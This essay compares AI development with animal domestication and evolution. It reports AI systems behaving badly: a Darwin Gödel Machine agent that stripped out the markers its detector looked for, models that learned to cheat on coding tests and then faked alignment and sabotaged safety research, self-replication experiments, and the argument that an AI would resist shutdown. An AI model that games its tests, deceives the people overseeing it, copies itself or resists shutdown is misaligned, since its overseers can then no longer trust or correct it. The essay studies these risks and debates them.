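The best-known attempt to repeat domestication under controlled conditions began in Siberia in 1959. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know whether selecting foxes only for tameness would reproduce the changes that separate dogs from wolves. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, described its first 40 years in *American Scientist* in 1999.

Belyaev's team began with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change in temperament would come mainly from heredity. They tested each pup by offering it food while trying to stroke and handle it. They typically let no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed.

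By the sixth generation some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters, and the team created an "elite" class for them. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. By 1999, after the team had bred about 45,000 foxes over 30 to 35 generations, the share was 70% to 80%. The institute also bred a line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile to people. The two lines support Boudry and Friederich's claim that the result depends on what the breeder wants.

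But AI companies don't select models the way Belyaev selected foxes. He bred very strictly for one trait, tameness, and ignored whether a tame fox was useful for anything. A developer that rejected 95% of its models for insufficient obedience, regardless of how well they worked, would soon go out of business. An AI system might also work out what a test measures and act friendly to pass it, which a fox can't do.

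As the foxes became tamer, some also developed floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Belyaev thought these changes were by-products of selection for tameness, and the experiment became a leading piece of evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that supposedly appear together in domesticated mammals. In 2020 Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and two colleagues objected that the founding foxes descended from animals on fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some foxes there were friendly or had spotted coats long before the Siberian experiment.

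The objection seriously weakens the claim that selecting for tameness creates a set of physical changes. It weakens the main result less, since the proportion of very tame foxes still rose greatly under selection. It also means people should not infer that selection turned a wild animal into a pet in ten generations, because the founders came from stock that had already lived on farms for decades and carried much of the variation the breeders needed.

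The most useful lesson for AI may be that selection works quickly when a population already contains the trait in question. Language models learn from human writing, which contains examples of both loyalty and treachery, so selection among them would not have to create either from nothing. A reader of Boudry's essay argued in his favour that feral dogs still wag their tails and tend to lick people because they descend from animals that people bred. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep some of their trained docility, at least until selection had acted on them long enough to remove it.

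Biologists still disagree about how to define domestication. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), who still disagree with Lord and colleagues, largely accept that one rival definition removes the line between domesticated animals and those that merely live alongside people. House cats are a difficult case even for Boudry and Friederich, since most choose their own mates. Here *domestication* means selection in which people control reproduction and choose the traits they want, because the AI dispute is about that kind of control.

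### When selection on one trait changes another

Breeders can control reproduction completely and still get a trait they don't want. If a farmer keeps hens in shared cages and breeds from the best individual layers, some of those hens may lay well because they bully the others. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole families of hens by how well they did when caged together. Annual deaths in the shared cages fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. Earlier farmers had controlled which hens bred, but they had measured each hen's laying when they should have measured how the group did.

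In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande gave a formula for such side effects:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation, and β lists how strongly selection favours each trait, with the other traits held constant. G is a table of the inherited variation in each trait and the covariances between traits. A negative covariance means individuals with more of one trait tend to have less of the other.

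Suppose AI systems have two traits, capability and deference, meaning readiness to accept correction. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.4. Buyers want both, but they reward capability more, with selection of 0.5 on capability and 0.1 on deference. Deference then changes by

(−0.4 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.1) = −0.10.

Deference falls even though every buyer prefers more of it. If buyers raise selection on deference to 0.3, it rises by 0.10. The table shows how the change in deference also depends on the covariance, with selection on capability fixed at 0.5.

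| Selection on deference | Covariance | Change in capability | Change in deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.4 | +0.46 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | +0.38 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.54 | +0.30 |

These values are invented, and trained models need not follow the equation. It describes small inherited changes in a breeding population, whereas developers can train deference separately, or find a method that improves both traits and so changes the covariance. The example shows only that a preference for controllable products doesn't guarantee more controllable products. With a covariance of −0.4, selection on deference has to exceed 0.2 before deference increases. Raising it to 0.3 also reduces the gain in capability by about a sixth, which a company in a race may be unwilling to accept.

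Nobody has shown that the covariance for real AI systems is negative. It could be positive, since a more capable model may interpret instructions more accurately and make fewer mistakes carrying them out. Much of the 2026 argument between biologists and AI researchers depends on whether the covariance is positive or negative.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). *Evolvable AI* uses the term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Boudry answered them in an essay and then in a shorter letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July along with the three researchers' reply.

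Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it. This distinction is nearly the same as Boudry and Friederich's between domestication and going feral. Neither side thinks AI systems are already evolving freely, but they disagree about how close current methods come to that and whether breeding is safe in the meantime.

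A clear example of blind selection in software is Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray started in 1990. In a simulated computer, he placed an 80-instruction program that copied itself. Copying errors produced variation, and when the memory filled up, a routine deleted programs, mainly the oldest. Ray gave the programs no goal. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost their copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Programs that resisted the parasites then spread, followed by others that exploited the parasites.

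Tierra shows that selfish behaviour, in Hendrycks's sense, can evolve without intelligence or human writing to imitate. It also shows that people can contain an evolving population without choosing its traits, since Ray controlled the computer but parasites evolved without his selecting for them. But he built in the ability to copy from the start, and the programs had no task except to persist. Tierra supports the conditional claim that both sides already accept, but it doesn't show that commercial AI is approaching that condition.

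### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues give a more current example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents and which they think is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Its name refers to a theoretical machine that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. The Darwin version tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks parents from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have had few offspring. Each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which the system tests and keeps if it still works. The language model inside the agents stays the same, and only the surrounding code evolves, such as the tools for editing files. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real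 software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages.

Boudry replies that people set both tests, and performance on them largely decides which agents reproduce. The paper that introduced the system, *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), also supports him by reporting that the agents can't change how the system maintains the archive or selects parents. The paper leaves that ability for future work, so for now the process is breeding.

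It also illustrates how breeding can go wrong. The researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector looked for. People had chosen the aim, the test and the rules for reproduction, and still got an agent that defeated the test. They caught it because they could inspect the changes in its code. Their control over reproduction let them discard the agent, but had not prevented it from arising.

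The boundary Boudry relies on is also moving. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit their own self-modification procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, covers an agent that changes its own tools while working on a software problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how productive its descendants are. Editing the method of change is still different from choosing the standard of success. If people keep setting the tasks and deciding which agents to run, these systems remain domesticated. A system that could also rewrite the tests would be much harder to call domesticated.

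### Does having many breeders amount to an ecosystem?

Müller and colleagues object that talk of domestication assumes central control. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model and cheaply copy or modify it. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues point out that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A developer may select for docility, but an online platform may later select for the ability to attract attention, and a criminal for skill at evading filters.

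Boudry answers that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced the crops and breeds of medieval Europe this way, and their varied tastes pulled dogs in different directions. He thinks that having many selectors similarly makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. If a criminal breeds a model for fraud, the harm comes from the criminal's aims and not from blind evolution.

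He is right that decentralised selection isn't automatically blind. But different breeders can favour the same traits without meaning to. A hobbyist, a bank and a fraudster may want very different models, yet all three will find it easier to use one that runs on cheap hardware and keeps working when something interferes with it. Such traits can spread across the whole population. The refund agents in the earlier example spread this way.

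Developers also have less control over reproduction once a model's weights are public. A dog breeder can decline to breed from a dangerous dog, but the developer of an open-weight model can only withdraw it from sale, not delete the copies on other people's computers. Each copy has a human owner, but nobody can shut down every copy. This is a weaker form of domestication than Boudry and Friederich describe for a company that controls its own models, although the models still don't copy themselves.

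The criminal's model deserves more concern than Boudry's answer suggests. Someone who breeds software to evade filters and break into computers is selecting for traits that would help it survive without an owner. The software would serve human aims at first, but it could be unusually well suited to founding a feral population.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues' most important objection is that people select for different kinds of traits in animals and AI systems. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at opening gates. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control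 animals largely because they have more of that ability.

The fox experiment is a partial exception, because its breeders selected directly for how the animals responded to people. But they were not also trying to make the foxes more intelligent, so the experiment does not answer the objection. No domestic animal has been strongly selected for general intelligence over thousands of years by owners who intended to remain in charge, so the animal comparison is of very little use to either side on this question.

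Boudry points to chess engines, which people have selected for playing strength for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for dominance doesn't come automatically with cognitive ability. Someone would have to program it, or thousands of generations of blind selection would have to produce it.

Chess engines are good evidence against the idea that skill of any kind brings a will to power. In the terms of Lande's equation, they suggest a covariance of about zero between strength at chess and resistance to control. They are much weaker evidence about agents that write software, search for security flaws and persuade customers. A chess engine can't use its skill to keep itself running, because it can only make moves on the board. Many of the skills that make an agent useful could also help it get around a restriction,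 whatever leads it to try. Boudry also goes beyond the evidence when he allows only direct programming and blind selection as sources of a drive, since other sources have been proposed, such as instrumental convergence.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Müller and colleagues worry that greater capability gives AI systems more means of escaping control. Boudry replies that it does not give them a motive to escape, and both claims could be true. A company reassured about motives by the chess example would be no better able to stop a capable system that had acquired a motive by accident.

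*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) refers to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which amounts to saying that the covariance between them is negative, but it gives no measurement. Rinehart's claim that competition improves alignment suggests a positive covariance, which would be reassuring, but the claim depends on tests that may miss what matters. Researchers could try to settle this by comparing how often models of different ability accept correction when they don't appear to be under test. Until they do, neither sign should count as established.

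### Failures that selection does not see

Müller and colleagues add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, as a breeder judges a dog. Such testing may miss rare disasters. Boudry accepts this but answers that dog breeders long succeeded under the same limitation.

The comparison leaves out a difference of scale. Suppose an agent makes a catastrophic error once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such error (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). If customers then give copies of the agent a million tasks a day, the copies will make an average of ten such errors a day. A dog with a rare flaw in its temperament bites a few people at most, but a model's flaw is present in every copy, and customers can start thousands of copies before anyone finds it.

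This can happen without evolution, and the error need not be selfish. It is a reason to test systems in other ways, such as examining what happens inside them, and to release them slowly. It supports Müller and colleagues' claim that breeding can go wrong more than it supports their claim that a new form of life may be coming.

### What imperfect containment breeds

Both sides agree that trying to eradicate a feral population could make it hardier. According to the institute's summary, imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

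An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a million copies of a self-replicating program are running, and one has a change that makes it harder to detect. Each month a security sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-detect ones, and the survivors multiply tenfold before the next sweep. Ordinary copies fall to a tenth of their number each month, while hard-to-detect ones increase fivefold. After four months the total has dropped from a million to about 700, which would look like success. After six months there is one ordinary copy and more than 15,000 hard-to-detect ones.

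The calculation assumes that the copies keep multiplying and pass on the change. If a sweep can delete 95% of the hidden copies, their number halves each month and they die out. Imperfect control can therefore work if it removes even the most resistant variants faster than they multiply. Müller and colleagues are right about the direction of selection but overstate the case if they mean that only perfect control can succeed.

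Boudry accepts that a feral population of AI systems would probably be very hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Developers of computer viruses and security software have competed for decades, and the viruses have not brought down the world's computers. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down the feral ones.

Computer viruses are a less reassuring precedent than they appear, because people write most of the changes in them, while feral AI would adapt by itself. The comparison with parasites depends on whether feral AI would need people. It might at first, since people run the power stations and data centres, but an organism that competes with another for resources has no such reason to leave it alive. Boudry acknowledges that early humans helped drive several large animal species to extinction, but replies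 that feral AI would face capable AI defenders, whereas the mammoths had none. That seems a reasonable hope, though the defenders would have to be at least as capable as the systems they hunt and stay domesticated.

The sides also differ over how much time people would have before dangerous drives evolved. Boudry expects this to take thousands or even millions of generations, and he points out that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals. Hendrycks had already argued that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and that software can pass through many generations in an hour. The speed depends on which part of the system is evolving. A program can rewrite its instructions or tools in seconds, while training a leading model from scratch takes months and a large data centre. Fast evolution would therefore act mainly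 on instructions and tools, as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine, unless AI systems gained the means to retrain the underlying models.

### Copying, lineages and the ban

Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves. In 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could do so. A 2026 study found that language models could break into other computers and install copies of themselves there. Müller and colleagues say that these results did not come from evolution but could make the transition to an ecosystem possible.

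They show that one barrier has weakened. An AI system can't go feral unless it can copy itself, and tests that once gave some assurance that systems couldn't no longer give it. But for natural selection to begin, the copies would have to differ, pass on their differences, and keep reproducing outside the laboratory while people tried to stop them. A stray copy of a large model would also have to find and keep expensive hardware to run on.

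Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn these missing steps into a test. They would ask whether an AI system can become a lineage, and would examine five properties:

- whether it can make new copies or start new instances of itself;
- whether its instructions, memories or tools persist in later versions;
- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting its own code;
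- whether something, such as benchmark scores or sales, selects among the versions;
- whether it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots.

A refund agent that updates its own saved notes has the second and third properties, and sales supply the fourth. It becomes much more worrying if someone also lets it rent computers and start new agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine has heredity, variation and selection, but it creates agents only through a fixed outer program. This list is more useful to a regulator than the words "breeder" and "ecosystem" because an inspector can check each item separately. But most useful agents will have several of the properties, so the decision depends on thresholds. Rana and Singh propose some strict ones, including that systems may not rent cloud computers without human approval or deploy themselves unsupervised. They would also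 require developers to record each system's ancestry.

Müller and colleagues defend immediate regulation with the precautionary principle, that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames it for holding back nuclear power and genetically modified crops that could have saved lives. His objection is stronger against some measures than others. Keeping self-replicating agents off the open internet would do very little harm, since few customers need a product that spreads by itself. The institute's summary calls for something much broader, central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Open-weight models probably could not survive such a rule, and losing them would hurt researchers and small firms.

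Müller and colleagues propose a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, and Boudry endorses this narrower measure. He thinks somebody will eventually release one anyway, by accident or on purpose.

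## Humans and contraception: does evolution predict what training produces?

Boudry and Friederich left open whether ordinary training, in which people choose every task and score, could give an AI system aims that nobody wanted. The best-known argument that it could starts from human evolution. For hundreds of thousands of years, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet couples can use condoms to have sex without having a baby.

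Selection could not give our ancestors the wish to spread their genes, because nobody had the concept of a gene. In his early essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that natural selection works only through the actual consequences of a trait, and that people have understood this connection for less than two centuries. People instead evolved desires for sex, sweetness, status and affection, which usually led to children at the time. These desires persisted after the environment changed, so the taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to buy biscuits. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one after a "technological upgrade".

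The same could happen to the refund agent. Suppose that in every training case a correct refund also pleased the customer. An agent whose goal is to follow the policy and an agent whose goal is to please customers would get identical scores. If the shop later lets the agent hand out vouchers, the second agent would have a new way to please customers, and the shop may lose a lot of money before it finds out which goal its agent has.

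### From red doors to superintelligence

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give the technical version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish a system's purpose from the goal it pursues, if it pursues one. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, but it doesn't pursue any goal. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a goal represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters, and it may produce a model that is also an optimiser. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". Its goal is whichever one training happened to find that performed well, not one that a person wrote.

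Training can therefore go wrong in two ways. The *outer* alignment problem is to make the training score match what the developers intend, and OpenAI failed at this when it gave too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. The *inner* alignment problem, which the contraception argument concerns, is to make the model's own goal match the score.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to get through mazes in which all the doors are red. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that rewarded reaching anything red would give the same score in every training maze, so training in those mazes cannot distinguish the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the objects. This failure is worse than ordinary incompetence because the agent would still navigate as skilfully as before.

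Evolution takes up only a few paragraphs of their paper. In a footnote, they say they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and offer it as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof". They also drop an older term, "optimization daemons", which came out of discussions about humans and evolution and made what it described sound too human.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the comparison a much larger part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online supplement, they illustrate how training can miss its aim by imagining an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, any of which would get the barn painted. They then ask why men don't queue at sperm banks, where a donor could have hundreds of offspring.

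Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for $1, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children. About 49% of the more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares count the offer as equal to 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes a person has. But a parent passes on only 23 chromosomes to each child, so the true figure is about twice as high. They advise readers not to take the poll very seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

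This argument does not imply that AI will want what animals want. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human love and friendship depended on features of our ancestors' evolution that gradient descent lacks. They expect "an alien mechanical mind", a phrase quoted in Lawfare. LeCun and Zador's objection that AI systems never went through natural selection therefore does not address this argument. The book's case that an unintended goal would lead to human extinction depends on further premises, such as instrumental convergence.

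### Genes, brains and parameters

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives the most detailed reason for thinking that training is a different sort of process. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect it often cite the speed at which human abilities outgrew anything evolution had built. Pope's account of what happened runs as follows:

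1. Evolution changes genes, which build a brain and set its learning rules, including what feels rewarding.
2. Each brain then learns for itself. At two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one.
3. Death destroys nearly everything that brain learned.
4. Once culture let people pass on even a small part of their learning, knowledge grew far faster than genes could change.

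Evolution therefore never adjusted anyone's adult behaviour directly, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. Pope compares repeating evolution's failure in AI to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. He says a developer would have to build one learning system inside another, leave human values out of the inner system's goal, give that system billions of times more learning than the outer one, and let it run unsupervised.

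Pope also counts people in the Stone Age and people today as separate training runs, because they have different brains that learned in different worlds. On this view, contraception isn't a case of a trained system meeting a new environment. This is a good point about the species, but it works less well for individuals. The women who first took the pill in 1960 had all grown up without it and still saw its advantages. Pope could answer that they went on learning as adults, and his point about the two levels holds whether or not that answer succeeds.

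In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against the 2025 book that the genome holds very little information compared with the brain, so evolution could only influence motives coarsely. They think gradient descent is closer to the way a person learns. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". That is roughly right, though children raised in a strict faith don't always keep it.

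*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* objects that developers can decide what to reward, whereas the brain's rewards are fixed and some of them reinforce lying, cruelty and cheating. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that "fitness" only measures how strongly selection is acting, while the traits selection favours keep changing. Someone training a program to classify pictures rewards the same thing throughout, so the program should be more likely to do what was rewarded. This objection fits a picture classifier better than a chatbot, whose developers combine several scores and change the mixture, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

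Language models also start from human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that pretraining probably gives them human-like concepts of honesty and helpfulness very early. Stone Age humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a desire to it. But a modern model can explain its developers' intentions in detail, and training may be able to connect its behaviour to that understanding. The selective-breeding essay concedes that a model can understand an aim without having it, since a model that has only been pretrained can play many different villains. The essay on human-like motives adds that a system that only has to follow instructions safely can tolerate more error in its motives than one that pursues its own long-term plans for the world.

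Finally, developers can correct a model's behavior after releasing it. Barnett and colleagues attribute the growing obedience of models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 to repeated release, observation and repair. Natural selection has had only a few generations to respond to the pill, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days.

A bolder objection denies that there was a mismatch. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* holds that people who care about their families and want to pass on some of their traits are already partly doing what selection favoured. It also doesn't count copies of genes that don't produce carriers of one's traits, which would make the superbeing's offer of scattered chromosomes much less attractive, even by evolution's standard. People in most rich countries now have too few children to replace themselves, which is awkward for this view. But there are eight billion humans,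 so "partly aligned" is a fair description of the species.

### How defenders of the comparison reply

Pope concludes that if we understand why human abilities leapt ahead, and the cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from a reference class. An insurer can usually keep using its accident records after someone has explained each crash, but if all the crashes happened on ice, it should not use them to set premiums in Cairo. Pope's conclusion likewise depends on whether the two-level structure caused the human outcomes and is absent from AI development. He has argued this better for the leap in ability than for the mismatch in goals. Even on the leap, a reader of his essay pointed out that farming societies made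 a second one long after culture had begun.

*Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, by Buckman, defends the comparison mathematically. Under some assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness, which makes evolution a slow and noisy form of gradient descent. Lande's equation, from the study of breeding, has this form. Buckman's result answers the objection that the two processes move in unrelated ways, but not Pope's objection that evolution changes genes while training changes the machinery of behaviour.

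Defenders of the 2025 book replied that critics had expected too much from the analogy. They said evolution shows only that the link between training and the resulting goals is complicated. Their pessimism comes from other premises: that some mismatches stay hidden, some are hard to fix, and some appear only after a system has reflected on its own goals or built its successors. They add that nobody can rehearse the most important change, from having few options to having enormous power, because a laboratory can't convincingly offer a model the chance to rule a country.

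Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this makes good behaviour today weak evidence of alignment. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they suggest that a smarter Claude might invent something that is to harmlessness what birth control is to reproduction. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits of planning to poison the office. They say that such a suspicion is implausible without specific evidence, and that a theory fitting both good and bad conduct can't be tested.

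In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from edge cases, including a Claude model that cheated on coding tasks and ChatGPT's flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are rare, and human rather than alien. As a reader of their essay observed, calling the failings human isn't very comforting, because a person with superhuman abilities and selfish aims would also be dangerous.

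In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure that current safety work won't be enough. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at roughly 1% to 10% and still calls the danger of a takeover "enormously important". The contraception example can't settle whether his estimate or near-certainty is closer to the truth.

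### What one example can show

If a process has even once selected for one result and produced a creature that wants another, then selecting for a result doesn't guarantee a system that wants it. Hubinger and colleagues used the comparison with evolution to show little more than this.

A single case shows little about how often training ends in a serious mismatch. Suppose some unknown fraction of all training processes end in one, and we start by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If we then pick one process at random and find a mismatch, Bayes' rule gives a 95% chance that the fraction lies between about 16% and 99%. The human case is weaker evidence than a random pick, because people chose it for the mismatch it displays, and Pope denies that it belongs in the same class as AI training.

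More examples from animals would add less evidence than their number suggests. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, explain that biologists infer a general pressure from several separate origins. Sharks and dolphins reached the same shape from very different ancestors, which is evidence that moving through water favors that shape. Many animals have hooves, but they inherited them from a common ancestor, so the number of hoofed species adds little. A male jewel beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle is another case of an evolved want going wrong, but that want came from the same kind of process as ours. Learning how often *training* goes wrong requires studying systems that people trained.

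The example can also easily support the opposite conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* disputes the book's claim that sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, is a departure from what evolution "wanted". The reviewer argues that obesity harms health and fertility, so a sweetener that replaces sugar brings people closer to evolution's target.

### Goals that went wrong in the laboratory

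In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment much like the maze with red doors. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past the coin to the end, still avoiding obstacles as well as before. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common. The same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the agent was paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it followed the partner and lost points at each step.

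The agents in these experiments learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, which demonstrates the inner alignment problem without relying on an analogy with evolution. But the agents were small, and running to the right is not what people usually mean by a drive.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broad bad behaviour. This matters commercially because developers can accidentally reward another narrow kind of bad behaviour, reward hacking.

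In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of that risk by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, using coding tasks from its own production training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the researchers gave models hints about ways to cheat and then trained them on tasks where cheating worked. The models learned to cheat. They also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged AI safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, none of which the training had rewarded. The most reliable remedy tested was inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training instructions describing the cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated, but they did not develop the wider misconduct.

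Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment in September 2026 with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. They then combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. Some measures came from an automated auditor and others from staged scenarios. In one scenario, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

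Before the coding tasks, they also trained some copies of the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults.

| Training | Did the model learn to cheat? | Misconduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | Yes, in almost every attempt by the end | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| Faulty tasks, with cheating described as acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
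| Repaired tasks | No | Low |
| Invented documents, then faulty tasks | Yes, and sooner | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

The documents made things worse. All four runs that used them scored higher than all five runs that didn't, which would happen by chance about once in 126 times. Yet before the coding tasks, these copies had seemed convinced by the documents. They spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged, though they already did somewhat worse on one of the staged scenarios. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened a link the model already made between cheating and being bad. The method can still create new associations, because in a separate test, documents that tied reward hacking to particular ethical opinions produced models with those opinions.

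These results show that the effect is real, but not how often it appears in products. The tasks could not be solved honestly, the model had hints, and another AI model judged its conduct in scenarios that invited wrongdoing. The remedy is less certain. Jose and Stastny report that another 2026 replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the evidence that reward hacking spreads to other behaviour as fairly general, and calls for measures at every stage of development.

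### Does the analogy still have work to do?

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist offers the evolution of human intelligence as empirical evidence, but his opponent had hoped for evidence about AI. Such evidence now exists, so the analogy is no longer needed to show that training for one result can produce something else.

The analogy is also a poor guide to the details. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* includes an answer that credits it with other successes, such as the parallel between antibiotic resistance and models that become robust when developers train them against attacks. But no one would guess from the example of condoms that telling a model in one sentence that it may cheat could stop the cheating from spreading into sabotage. That sentence can work only because the model understands it, and the spread probably depends on what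 the model learned from human writing about the kind of person who cheats. So the human text that Pope's side finds reassuring may also be a source of the trouble. The outcome looks more like the "human" failings Barnett and colleagues describe than like an alien mind, and it happened under the fine-grained training that was supposed to keep behaviour close to what developers reward.

The selective-breeding essay concludes that no analogy can replace studying how trained models behave, and Jose and Stastny's experiment shows how hard that study can be. A developer that interviewed the experiment's model about cheating before putting it to work would have heard a consistent, well-defended opinion but learned almost nothing about what further training would do. After inoculation prompting, the model still cheats. Repairing the tests removes both the cheating and its side effects, but a developer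 can repair only the faults it has found.

For now, comparison with evolution is most useful for choosing which experiments to run. In the CoinRun experiments, researchers moved the coin. Following the example of contraception, they could instead change what an agent can do, by giving it a new tool or a wider permission, and watch whether it still pursues the result its developers scored. Researchers can do this safely with small powers, such as the refund agent's vouchers, but not with very large ones. For those, the analogy can still be a reason for suspicion, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the suspicion is to be true.

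## Shutdown tests: self-preserving behaviour in systems that did not evolve

The prediction that an AI system will resist shutdown doesn't depend on comparing it to an animal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off. A robot that works this out and acts on it would resist being switched off, whether or not it fears death or descends from anything that did.

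Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the argument general. He warned that a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully, because the same intermediate steps are useful for many goals. He called the resulting tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Here the word has a stronger meaning, a lasting motive that operates across situations. Omohundro's definition also covers a robot that protects itself only until the coffee arrives.

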